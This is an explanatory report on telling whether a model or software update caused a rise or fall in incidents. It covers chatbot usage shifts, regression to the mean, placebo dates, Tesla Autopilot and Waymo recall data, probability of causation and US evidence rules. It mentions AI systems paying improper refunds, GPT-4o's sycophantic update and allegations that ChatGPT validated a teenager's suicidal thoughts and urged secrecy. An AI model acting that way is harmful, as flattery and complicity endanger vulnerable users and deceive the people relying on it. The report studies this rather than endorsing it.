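A release can also change who uses a product and what they say to it. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the public forum. Among posts about daily or repeated use, personal and emotional disclosures made up 16% before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and 28.8% afterwards. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it also began to rise around the release.

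A shift like this can raise the incident rate even if the model treats each kind of conversation exactly as before. Suppose that emotional conversations lead to 20 incidents per million and all others to 1 per million:

before: 0.16 × 20 + 0.84 × 1 = 4.0 incidents per million

after: 0.288 × 20 + 0.712 × 1 = 6.5 incidents per million

The rate ratio is 1.6, although neither kind of conversation has become more dangerous. (The two shares come from forum posts and are only illustrative. Dai and colleagues cite an OpenAI study that put companionship and social-emotional issues at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages.)

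An investigator can remove the effect of a change in the mix of conversations by standardising, which means applying the new version's rates to the old mix. If the new model also raises the rate in emotional conversations from 20 to 25, the overall rate becomes 7.9, almost double the original 4.0. With the old mix it would be 0.16 × 25 + 0.84 × 1 = 4.8, or 1.2 times the original, so most of the rise came from the change in mix. The calculation needs a count of incidents and sessions for each kind of conversation, which usually only the provider has.

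Whether to adjust for the change in mix depends on the question. If people confided in GPT-4o because it was warmer than its predecessor, the extra incidents are a consequence of releasing it, and a regulator deciding whether the release was wise should count them. If the increase came from a news story or from the memory feature that OpenAI rolled out in April 2024, the new weights did not cause it. Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim. Their method also allowed trends to change only at the dates of twelve major releases, so a rise that began between two of those dates would appear to start at one of them.

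The mix of users also affects complaints about the next release. In the week after OpenAI launched GPT-5, users wrote 1,332 posts complaining about the new version, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 406 (30.5%) involved emotional engagement with ChatGPT. The same launch would probably have drawn fewer complaints two years earlier, when fewer people wrote about being attached to the product.

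People may also give a better model harder work. If a company's coding agent fails less often than its predecessor at both easy and hard tasks, and developers respond by giving it more hard ones, the improvement can look like a decline.

| | Failures on easy tasks | Failures on hard tasks | Share of tasks that are hard | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 25% | 10% | 7.0% |
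| New model | 4% | 20% | 40% | 10.4% |

The overall failure rate rises by almost half, although the new model is better at everything. To avoid concluding that the new model is worse, reviewers can grade each task's difficulty from its description, without seeing which model attempted it or how the attempt turned out, and then compare the versions within each grade.

### Why incidents often fall after any fix

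Companies usually act when incidents or complaints peak. But a peak is often partly bad luck, so the next month is likely to be better even if the company does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose the shop handles 20,000 chats a month and averages 20 improper refunds. By chance alone, the worst month in a year will have about 28. If the manager rolls back the model after that month, she should expect 20 the next month even if the rollback did nothing. If she had rewritten the prompt instead, she would have seen the same fall and credited the prompt.

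The error is harder to notice when the new model has a real effect. Suppose the new model raised the average from 20 to 24 incidents a month, and the manager rolled it back after the worst of its first six months, which would have had about 30. The count would then fall by 10 on average, but only 4 of that would come from removing the new model.

Comparing the months after the fix with all the months under the new version, not just the last and worst one, reduces the bias. Another remedy is to compare the shop with one that had an equally bad month and left its system alone. How long the rise lasted is also evidence, because an unlucky month is usually followed by an ordinary one. At Replika, the share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level on almost every day until the end of February, which is too persistent to be a random peak.

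### Checks to run, in order

Placebo dates come first because they need only old records. The investigator picks earlier dates when the change record shows no relevant change, then runs the same analysis at each. Hua's study of Claude Fable 5 tested one earlier period this way. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) used 66 placebo dates.

One study tested whether people asked each other for less help on Reddit after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It compared monthly posts in three kinds of help-seeking community with posts in 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting. It used the same six calendar months before and after the launch to avoid seasonal effects, then repeated the analysis at every earlier date the data allowed.

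Posts to communities for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities (p = 0.002), but this is not strong evidence that ChatGPT had replaced them. The same analysis found an average fall of about 18% at placebo dates before ChatGPT existed, because these communities had been shrinking at that pace for years.

For communities that give practical advice, the placebo estimates averaged close to zero, which makes the result at the launch more believable. Posts there rose by 5.1%, and the interval excludes any fall larger than 3.4%. Earlier studies, some of them on other platforms, had reported falls of up to 25%. Neighbouring placebo dates share ten of their twelve months, so the 66 placebo results are far from 66 independent tests. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore rely on the average of these results and treat the spread only as a description.

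Tests on placebo dates can't rule out the effect of another event during the real comparison period. When Ibrahim and Zaki extended their analysis to 2024–25, posting in the advice communities was 24% higher relative to the hobby communities (p = 0.04). During that period, Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and began showing AI-written summaries in its search results in May 2024. Some of the new posts may also have been AI-written.

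They could estimate the last of these with software that detects AI-written text, and found that the share of such posts had grown only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities. They could not separate the effects of the two changes at Google from those of ChatGPT, so they did not attribute the rise to ChatGPT. Their six-month comparison avoided both changes but covered only the early months, when fewer people used ChatGPT.

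The second check uses an unaffected outcome, which the rival causes would change but the model could not. If the shop's phone staff don't use the assistant, their improper refunds are a good choice. A refund trick that spread online would raise both their count and the assistant's, while a fault in the new model would raise only the assistant's. Tribbia tested his method this way on synthetic data in which better quality made people more likely to be active but did not change how many prompts they sent. The method detected the effect on activity and found no significant effect on the number of prompts (p = 0.288).

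The next check is for a dose-response relationship. If the new version causes the incidents, the incident rate should rise with the share of requests it answers, by the amount the dilution formula predicts. With a true rate ratio of 3, the observed ratio should be 1.2 when the new version answers 10% of requests, 2.0 at 50% and 3.0 at 100%. Press coverage tends to jump on launch day and then fade, so its effect would not follow those steps. The check is weaker if the provider gave the new version to its heaviest users first, because they may have more incidents per session under any version.

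A reversal is more convincing evidence when the company undoes one change at a time. On 24 March 2023, Replika let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version. According to *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, Kuyda wrote that a common theme in users' stories was that their companion's personality was gone. The option restored erotic roleplay, but if it also restored an older model, a recovery among those users could not separate the effect of the filter from the effect of the model change. The posts in De Freitas and colleagues' data end in February, so they don't show whether users recovered. In the example with the new prompt, the company would have to restore the old model and the old prompt separately to discover that either one alone removes most of the incidents.

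The last check is whether the same shift appears at several deployers, which takes the most cooperation. Suppose five shops move to the same snapshot in different months. If the model made no difference and each shop's incident rate was equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all five rising would be 1 in 32. Because the shops switched in different months, a single news story or a Christmas rush can't explain all five rises. A single event could explain them if the provider moved an alias and all five shops switched on the same day.

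If improper refunds rise only at the shops whose prompts tell the assistant to side with the customer, the cause is probably the combination of the new model and that instruction. The investigator can test this by replaying the same refund disputes from one of those shops on both model versions, with and without the instruction.

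## Judging whether a software update stopped road incidents

Road incidents should suit before-and-after comparisons better than chatbot incidents do. Car companies update driving software remotely, so thousands of cars can change version within days while the roads and traffic laws stay the same. In the United States, companies must also report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). But the public often can't see which version a car was running or how far the fleet had driven on it.

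### What crash reports reveal about the version

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on at the time or shortly before. The report form has a field for the system's version. A company can claim that three entries are confidential business information: the version, its written account of the crash, and whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for. NHTSA then removes the claimed entries from the data it publishes. Tesla has routinely made such claims.

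A reader may learn that a Tesla using driver assistance hit a parked van in March, but not which software version the car was running. Guessing the version from the date is unreliable because cars don't all install an update on the same day.

NHTSA has more crash data than the public, but its data are also incomplete. For 510 Tesla crashes reported between August 2022 and August 2023, its investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had videos and logs for only some crashes, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Tesla doesn't know about every crash either. It mostly receives crash data when a car fires an airbag or a similar device, and only if the antenna survives and the car has a mobile signal. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record.

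Crash reports also omit miles driven, which are needed to calculate an incident rate. For Tesla, the mileage data has to come from the company, and the first case shows what can happen when it is incomplete.

### Tesla's Autosteer and the missing miles

Tesla released Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane, in October 2015. Autosteer and cruise control that adjusts to traffic together make up Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. In May 2016 a driver using Autopilot died in Florida when his car hit a lorry crossing the road. NHTSA opened an investigation, which it closed in January 2017 without identifying a defect. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) stated that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had dropped "by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation", a claim that drew wide publicity.

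NHTSA published a chart of the two crash rates but not the crash counts or mileage behind them. Quality Control Systems Corp., a Maryland statistics firm, requested the data in February 2017. The agency refused, saying that releasing the data would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". It handed the data over 641 days after the request, following a lawsuit. The firm's re-analysis, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), reports that the data covered 43,781 cars.

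To calculate crash rates before and after Autosteer was installed, an analyst needs each car's mileage at installation. Tesla instead supplied the last mileage reading before installation and the first one after it. If the two readings match, the mileage at installation is known, but often they differed, or one or both were missing.

| Cars | Readings around installation | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
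|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,714 | Both, and they match | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| 8,881 | Both, with a gap between them | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| 14,260 | Only the one after | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| 14,791 | Neither | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All 43,781 | | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

A crash here means one in which an airbag deployed, and the totals include 135 cars with other irregular records. The missing miles affect the answer.

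1. **Reproduce the original claim.** NHTSA divided the totals: 86 / 64.8 gives 1.33 crashes per million miles before Autosteer, and 192 / 235.9 gives 0.81 after it. The rate ratio is 0.61, a fall of 39%.
2. **Look for crashes without miles.** The third and fourth groups contribute 18 crashes to the "before" period but no miles at all, which inflates the "before" rate. Using only the first two groups, the rates are 68 / 64.7 = 1.05 and 109 / 116.1 = 0.94. The fall shrinks to 11%, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.66 to 1.21, so there may have been no fall.
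3. **Look for miles that nobody counted.** Cars in the second group drove roughly 58 million miles between their two readings, and NHTSA assigned these miles to neither period. If all of them came after installation, the group's rate ratio is 0.23. If half did, it is 0.70. If all of them came before installation, it is 1.6.
4. **Use the cars with complete records.** In the first group, the rate rises from 32 / 42.0 = 0.76 to 64 / 52.8 = 1.21, which is an increase of 59%.

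The same data therefore support a 39% fall or a 59% rise, depending on which cars the analyst includes. NHTSA had reported that only about a third of the cars drove any miles before installation. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that at least 28,904 cars, about two-thirds, had done so, and that NHTSA had counted the pre-installation miles for only half of those cars.

The 59% rise is weak evidence that Autosteer made driving more dangerous. The interval for the ratio of 1.59 runs from 1.04 to 2.43, and the cars with complete records are only 13% of the total. Nobody has explained why their records were complete. The data include only cars that received Autosteer, so cars scrapped after an earlier crash are missing, which makes the "before" rate too low. The re-analysis also found that cars with more miles were less likely to have crashed, which the firm took as a possible sign that even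 these records were inaccurate.

Peter Bishop, a safety specialist at the consultancy Adelard, tried to estimate the missing mileage. In *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW* (2019), a mailing-list message, he put the uncertainty in the "before" rate for the complete records at ±0.13 and in the "after" rate at ±0.15. Morgan's reply (2019) quotes Bishop's conclusion that, if his analysis is right, Autosteer makes "little or no difference" to the rate of airbag crashes. According to the re-analysis, insurance data from the Highway Loss Data Institute were also mixed, with 13% fewer collision claims for cars with Autopilot enabled but no significant change in claims for injuries or damage to other people's property.

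Even with perfect mileage data, the comparison could not have isolated the effect of Autosteer. The rates cover all miles, not just those driven on Autopilot, which would dilute any effect of Autosteer. Tesla also kept improving automatic emergency braking and cruise control after October 2015, and some of the earliest miles were driven before the cars had emergency braking or collision warnings switched on. In the terms used for chatbots, this was a mixed change, because the cars gained a new driving ability, new warnings and better braking over the same months.

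Quality Control Systems Corp. points out that NHTSA could have used a comparison group by asking Tesla for data on cars of the same models and years that never had Autopilot, and checking whether their crash rate fell over the same period. Autocar reported that NHTSA, when asked about the re-analysis, said only that it was reviewing the report "with interest".

### The Autopilot recall of December 2023

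In a later investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes from before September 2023 in which the system was allegedly on. After excluding crashes that other drivers caused, that were unclear or that did not involve Autopilot, it found three main types. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path. In 145, the car lost grip on a wet or slippery road. In 111, the driver appeared to have accidentally switched off the steering while the cruise control stayed on.

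The investigators concluded that many drivers had not been paying attention. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds. On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot and accepted that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the recall, which was a software update with five parts.

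| Part of the update | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Drivers can choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, and overriding the steering then switches off the cruise control too | Controls (optional on cars already sold) |
| Stricter checks on attention near traffic controls off the highway | Driver warnings |
| Closer monitoring just after Autopilot starts | Driver warnings |
| A one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings | Operating rules |
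| Larger alert text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y | Driver warnings |

None of these parts changed how the car detects obstacles or steers. The recall was a deployment-only change, so crashes that continued afterwards are evidence about whether the new warnings and rules kept drivers attentive, not about the driving model.

Crashes continued after the update. On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect, covering an estimated 2,031,220 cars. It had found 20 crashes in updated cars: 9 frontal crashes, 6 losses of grip and 5 accidental overrides (total from NHTSA's *ODI Resume*, 2024).

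Crashes may have become less frequent after the recall, but NHTSA's counts can't establish that they did. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these three types in roughly a year up to August 2023, or about 17 a month, and 20 in the four and a half months after the recall, or fewer than 5 a month. But the earlier figure covers every car with Autopilot, while the later one covers only cars with the update, which not all cars had at first. NHTSA also called its later count preliminary, and some crashes from early 2024 may not yet have reached it.

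The mix of crash types is no more informative. Before the recall, 45% of the crashes in the three categories were frontal, 31% were losses of grip and 24% were accidental overrides. Afterwards the shares were 45%, 30% and 25%. If the update had mainly prevented one type, we would expect that type's share to drop, but the 20 crashes after the recall are too few to reveal a moderate shift. An update that reduced all three types equally, or none of them, would also leave the mix unchanged.

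NHTSA's own test of the update is more direct evidence of whether it worked. When its engineers covered the camera that watches the driver and compared cars with and without the update, they couldn't detect a difference in when the warnings began. This suggests that the update barely changed one of the main safeguards when the camera is covered, but it doesn't show whether the update made a difference when the camera is uncovered.

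By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those it recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure exposure to the optional single-pull setting, which drivers have to turn on. They can also turn it off again, and NHTSA's testers were able to change it while driving. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2024) that he struggled to believe much analysis had gone into proving that the changes would improve safety.

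Around the same time, Tesla also released updates outside the recall to reduce skids on wet roads and high-speed crashes in turning lanes. If losses of grip fell in 2024, the recall and the wet-road update would both be plausible explanations. Tesla also adjusted the sensitivity of the new monitoring after releasing it, so the "after" period does not contain a single stable version of the recall software.

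In May 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for the data that could separate these effects. It requested each car's software, firmware and hardware versions, the date the car installed the recall update, and weekly mileage in three categories: Autopilot on with the update, Autopilot on without it, and Autopilot off. With those figures, NHTSA could run a difference-in-differences comparison of updated and not-yet-updated cars, which would account for the possibility that late updaters are less careful drivers in general.

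NHTSA does not appear to have published Tesla's mileage figures or announced a result. The 20 crashes are still the main public count, more than two years after the agency opened the query.

### Waymo and Austin's school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis. In Texas, vehicles must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to let children on or off. In autumn 2025, cameras in Austin recorded Waymo cars driving past stopped buses. Waymo attributed this to a software fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on.

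The recall covered software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. It affected 3,067 vehicles. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Waymo had updated all of them by 17 November, more than three weeks before it filed the recall. Filing the recall therefore did not change the vehicles' software, so the comparison should use the November dates.

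Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, lists 19 school bus violations by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year, 5 of them after Waymo's assurance on 5 November that updates were in place. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the 19 violations happened between 19 August and 14 November. The total reached 20 by 11 December, according to Community Impact (2025), and 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

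| Period | Software on the cars | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 4 November 2025 | Almost entirely the faulty releases | 14 |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Old and new releases, in unknown shares | 5 |
| 18 November 2025 to mid-January 2026 | All cars updated | 5 |

The district told Waymo that the 5 violations in early November showed that the updates were not working. Those violations are weak evidence, because they may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. The 5 violations after 17 November are much stronger evidence, because they show that the updates did not completely fix the problem, even if the violation rate fell.

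Whether the rate clearly fell depends on which weeks an investigator counts. The 5 violations in the eight weeks after the update work out to 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before it. But those eight weeks included Thanksgiving and the Christmas holidays, when school buses don't run. Removing about three weeks of holidays raises the later rate to about 1 a week, and leaving out the changeover in early November lowers the earlier rate to 1.3.

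| Comparison | Violations a week before | Violations a week after | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.41 (0.15 to 1.1) |
| School weeks only | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.68 (0.26 to 1.8) |
| School weeks, without the changeover | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.79 (0.29 to 2.2) |

The best estimate in every row is a fall, but all three intervals include no change. Waymo acted after a bad run, so the earlier rate may also be unusually high, in which case some of the fall would be regression to the mean. The best denominator would be the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus, but nobody has published it. The nearest figure is the fleet's total of about 2 million miles a week, which covers every city where Waymo operates. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) attributes that figure to NHTSA.

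The district's counts can't show whether the August release introduced the fault either. The school year began the day before that release, so the counts cover almost no time under the earlier software.

One of the later violations may not have been a software failure. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car reportedly stopped for a bus and then asked a remote human operator for help. Intelligibberish (2026) places the operator in Michigan, and HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* describes a January case in which the remote agent wrongly confirmed that no children were present. Both are secondary accounts. The National Transportation Safety Board is still investigating the 12 January incident and has not determined its cause. If the accounts are right, the driving software first acted correctly and the human oversight failed, so updating only the software would not necessarily have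 prevented the violation.

The district had asked Waymo to stop operating on school days from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo refused. Stopping during those hours would have prevented nearly all of the violations without any change to the software, but it would also have made it impossible to tell from Austin's counts whether the software had improved.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. It has not published the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

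The claim that "most" incidents came after the update doesn't show that the rate rose, because the two periods have very different lengths. About 13 school weeks passed between the start of term and the completed update, and up to 35 between the update and the query. Most incidents would fall in the later period even if the weekly rate had dropped by half. Having more taxis on the road in the later period would also increase its share of incidents.

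Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If citations are a good guide to incidents, this claim makes the November update look less effective. Most of the incidents would then have happened between mid-November and March, which is about 12 to 15 school weeks. That is roughly as long as the period before the update, so the weekly number can't have fallen much, and a later change would explain the improvement. If incidents continued after March without citations, the November update could have reduced the rate, but Waymo's claim would be weak evidence that the problem had ended.

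An investigator could use Waymo's logs to distinguish between these explanations. For each time a car met a stopped school bus, the logs should show which software release the car was running, whether the car stayed stopped, and whether a remote operator intervened. The investigator could then calculate a violation rate for every release and count the operators' mistakes separately from the software's. NHTSA has said it will use the query to look for the causes of the incidents that happened after the update.

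## Moving from a changed rate to the cause of one incident

Even if Waymo published a violation rate for every software release, a parent whose child was nearly hit beside a school bus would not know whether the car would have stopped under a different release. A rate ratio describes all the incidents in a period together, and some of those violations would have happened under either release.

### From a rate ratio to a probability

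In the chatbot example, users reported 12 incidents in 40 million sessions before the new version and 30 in 50 million after it. At the old rate of 0.30 per million, the later period would have had 15 incidents, so the excess is 15. An investigator who picks one of the 30 at random has a 50% chance of picking one that the new version added.

The same reasoning works for any pair of rates. If the old rate is *r* and the new rate is RR × *r*, the excess as a share of the new rate is:

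attributable fraction = (RR × *r* − *r*) / (RR × *r*) = (RR − 1) / RR

The old rate cancels out, so the fraction depends only on the ratio. Applying the formula to each end of the ratio's interval gives an interval for the fraction. The chatbot's ratio of 2.0 (1.02 to 3.91) gives a fraction of 50% (2% to 74%). If publicity made each incident 1.5 times as likely to be reported, the corrected ratio is 1.33 and the fraction is 25%. The interval for the corrected ratio includes 1, so the new version may have added no incidents.

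### What the fraction assumes

The quantity an investigator wants is the probability that the incident would not have happened without the new version, given that it did happen with it. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity. They prove that it equals the attributable fraction under two assumptions:

- **No confounding.** The people who got the new version would have had the old incident rate if they had stayed on the old version.
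- **No prevention.** The new version never prevents an incident that the old one would have caused.

The second assumption rarely holds for AI models. Keeman and Keeman's tests, in which newer models missed fewer crises but gave more unsafe advice, suggest that new versions often fix some failures while adding others. The shop's old model paid 10 improper refunds per 10,000 chats, and its new model pays 30. If the new model repeats all 10 old mistakes, the swap is responsible for 20 of the 30, or 67%. If it avoids all 10 and makes 30 different mistakes, the swap is responsible for all 30, so 67% is a minimum. When the two rates are equal, the formula gives zero, but the probability that the swap caused a given incident could be anything up to 100%.

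Confounding can make the attributable fraction too high or too low. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how far off it can be. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who took the drug died, compared with 14 per 1,000 who did not. The attributable fraction is therefore 12.5%, which favours the manufacturer. Among patients who chose for themselves, half took the drug. Of those who took it, 2 per 1,000 died, compared with 28 per 1,000 of those who refused it.

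Together, the two sets of figures prove that the drug killed every user who died, even though the drug looks even safer in the second set. The trial shows that 14 per 1,000 of all patients would die without the drug, which is 28 in 2,000. In the second set, 2,000 patients chose for themselves whether to take the drug, and 28 of the 1,000 who refused it died. Those deaths account for all 28 expected without the drug, so nobody who took it would have died without it. The drug therefore caused both deaths among the 1,000 users.

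Tian and Pearl contrived these numbers, and real data would have sampling error. But a provider could face the same situation if cautious customers chose one version and reckless customers chose the other. The provider could narrow the range in the same way if it had both results from a randomised rollout and records of what customers chose.

According to *Causal models in epidemiology*, Greenland and Robins showed in 1988 that the usual formula generally understates the share of cases that an exposure caused, because it misses cases that would have happened later without the exposure. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives the example of two exposed people, each with an unexposed twin. One exposed person dies during the study, and his twin dies later but before the study ends. The other pair survive. Each group has one death, so the risk ratio is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero,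 although the exposure shortened a life.

*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* reports that courts count an exposure as a cause if, without it, the event would have happened later or not at all. Making an event happen slightly sooner hardly matters for a refund, but it can be the whole harm in a death. The paper also describes confusing the attributable fraction with the probability that the exposure caused a particular event as a common fallacy.

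### What the log and a replay add

The attributable fraction gives every incident in the period the same probability. Evidence about the particular incident can raise or lower it.

The log matters most when the new version answered only some requests. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) gives the rule for uncertain exposure: multiply the probability of causation by the probability that the exposure took place, given that the harm occurred. If the shop's new model answers 16% of chats, it produces 4.8 of the 13.2 improper refunds per 10,000 chats, or 36%. Multiplying this by the 67% probability of causation gives a 24% probability that the version change caused a given improper refund. The calculation uses 36% rather than 16% because the new model fails more often, so its share of the improper refunds is larger than its share of the chats.

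The 24% chance that the version change caused the incident rises to 67% if the log shows that the new model handled the case, and falls to zero if the old model did. The rate ratio should also come from cases like the one under investigation. For example, a tripling of improper refunds is not evidence that the version change caused a customer to get a wrong delivery date.

A replay measures the two versions on the incident itself. The table applies the same formula to the replay's failure rates.

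| What the investigator knows about the improper refund | Minimum probability that the new version made the difference |
|---|---|
| The new version answers 16% of chats, and no log survives | 24% |
| The log shows that the new version answered | 67% |
| It answered, and in replays it fails in 36 of 60 runs and the old version in 1 of 60 | 97% |
| It answered, and in replays it fails in 36 of 60 runs and the old version in 30 of 60 | 17% |

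In the last row, the versions differ by so little that chance could explain the gap. These minimums assume, as before, that the new version would have failed whenever the old one would have, which is a strange assumption about two models that choose their words partly at random. In the lamp case, the old version paid in 20% of replays and the new one in 60%, which gives a minimum of 67%. If the old model's random choices would have been unrelated to the new one's, there is an 80% chance that the old model would have refused. An investigator can report both figures and explain the difference.

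Replays are less informative about long conversations, because with the old version the conversation might never have reached the final message. Replaying only that message can therefore understate the new version's effect. Some harms also depend on what happens after the reply. An improper refund is complete when the assistant pays it, but dangerous advice harms someone only if they act on it. In cases like the second, the investigator also needs the probability that a different reply would have led to a different outcome, which a replay can't provide.

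### When a better model or a human check would have been enough

Suppose an employee had to approve the lamp refund and did so without looking at the returns record. The old model would probably have refused the refund, and requiring a second approval would probably have stopped it. The rates at the start of this report show how such joint causes add up.

| Improper refunds per 10,000 chats | One approval | Two approvals |
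|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 1 |
| New model | 30 | 3 |

Of the 30 improper refunds, restoring the old model would prevent 20, or 67%. Keeping the new model and adding an approval would prevent 27, or 90%. The percentages add up to 157% because most of the refunds needed both a model that attempted them and a check that let them through, so they can't be read as shares of blame.

The main objection to treating a successful model swap as proof of a model fault is that a different change could also have reduced the incidents. Going back to the old model would show only that the new one was necessary for two-thirds of the improper refunds. Someone who had started by adding the second approval would have seen an even larger fall and could have blamed the shop just as confidently.

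People who stress model defects can fairly reply that after almost any accident, somebody can think of one more check that would have caught it. Showing that a check would have worked therefore proves little. Before the model changed, the single approval had kept losses at a level the shop accepted. The provider also sells the same weights to many businesses, so correcting the model once protects all of them, while a second approval protects one shop and slows every legitimate refund.

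The strength of the reply depends on what the provider told customers. If it presented the new version as a drop-in replacement, the shop had little reason to redesign its approvals. If it warned that the new version follows instructions more literally and advised customers to test it first, the shop is more responsible for not having done so. Both the provider and the shop can be at fault, as Anthropic concluded about its own cybersecurity incidents.

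A fix can also work in a different place from the fault. Grok 4's prompt edit limited a fault in the model, and a model change can likewise limit a fault elsewhere. If the shop's order system wrongly listed the lamp as returned, a more suspicious model that asked for a tracking number might stop the refund, although the order system was at fault. Experiments can establish which changes would have prevented an incident, but deciding whose fault it was also requires knowing what each party had agreed to do.

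### Doubled risk and later fixes in US courts

Civil courts in the United States generally ask whether the defendant's conduct more probably than not caused the harm. A rate ratio above 2 puts the attributable fraction above 50%. Tian and Pearl, citing a 1994 reference guide on epidemiology, report that courts have often used a doubled risk as a criterion for legal responsibility. They consider this test conservative because, without confounding, the probability that the conduct caused the harm is at least as high as the attributable fraction.

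*Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, points out that a ratio below 2 does not show that causation is unlikely, because the fraction is only a minimum. The chatbot's ratio of exactly 2.0 would fall just short of the threshold, and the ratio of 1.33 would fall well short. Someone harmed by that chatbot would need evidence about their own case, such as a log and a replay.

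Federal courts also limit the use of evidence that incidents stopped after a company withdrew a version. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff can't use a measure that would have made an earlier harm less likely to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The court may admit it for other purposes, such as challenging a witness's credibility, or proving ownership, control or the feasibility of precautions if the defendant disputes them, according to the text in CustomsMobile's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*. For instance, if the shop claimed that it had no say over which model it used, a plaintiff might be allowed to show that it later switched back.

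Suppose someone sued in federal court over a harm that the sycophantic GPT-4o update caused on 26 April 2025. OpenAI's rollback two days later looks like a subsequent remedial measure under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, so the plaintiff probably couldn't use it to prove that the update was defective. The plaintiff could still show that incidents rose when the update launched, because the launch was not a remedy. A jury might therefore see evidence of the rise but not of the fall after the rollback, while an investigator would rely on both. Because of the same rule, replays that compare the suspect version with its predecessor are probably safer evidence than replays on the model that replaced it after the harm.

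*Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) notes that the text of Rule 407 does not define which measures it covers, so courts interpret it differently. Since a 1997 amendment, the federal rule has not covered measures taken before the injury, according to North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2014). So if a provider releases a safer version in March and a shop that kept the old one harms a customer in May, the rule does not exclude evidence of the March release.

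Who made the change can also matter. In *Diehl v. Blaw-Knox* (2004), the Third Circuit mainly considered whether the rule excludes evidence of a fix by someone who is not a party to the lawsuit. That question would arise if a customer sued only the shop and the provider had replaced the model since the incident.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide on 11 April. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, validated his suicidal thoughts, discussed methods with him and encouraged him to hide his intentions from his family. They attribute ChatGPT's behavior to several decisions by OpenAI.

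| Date | What the parents allege | Difficulty for a version comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse discussion of self-harm with guidance to stay in the conversation | GPT-4o launched five days later, so monthly counts would mix the two |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launched GPT-4o after squeezing months of safety testing into a week | New weights arrived together with features such as memory |
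| 12 February 2025 | OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content | The change was to the Model Spec, not to a model already in use |

According to the parents, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. They link this to the February revision. But this compares one person before and after the revision, and a deepening crisis could have produced the same rise even if the model had not changed. They also say ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with him in January, so the revision can't explain how those conversations began, though it may have affected how they continued.

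The parents also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update released in late April 2025, two weeks after Adam's death, so that version can't have caused it. The admission may still be evidence that the company's training could produce such behaviour.

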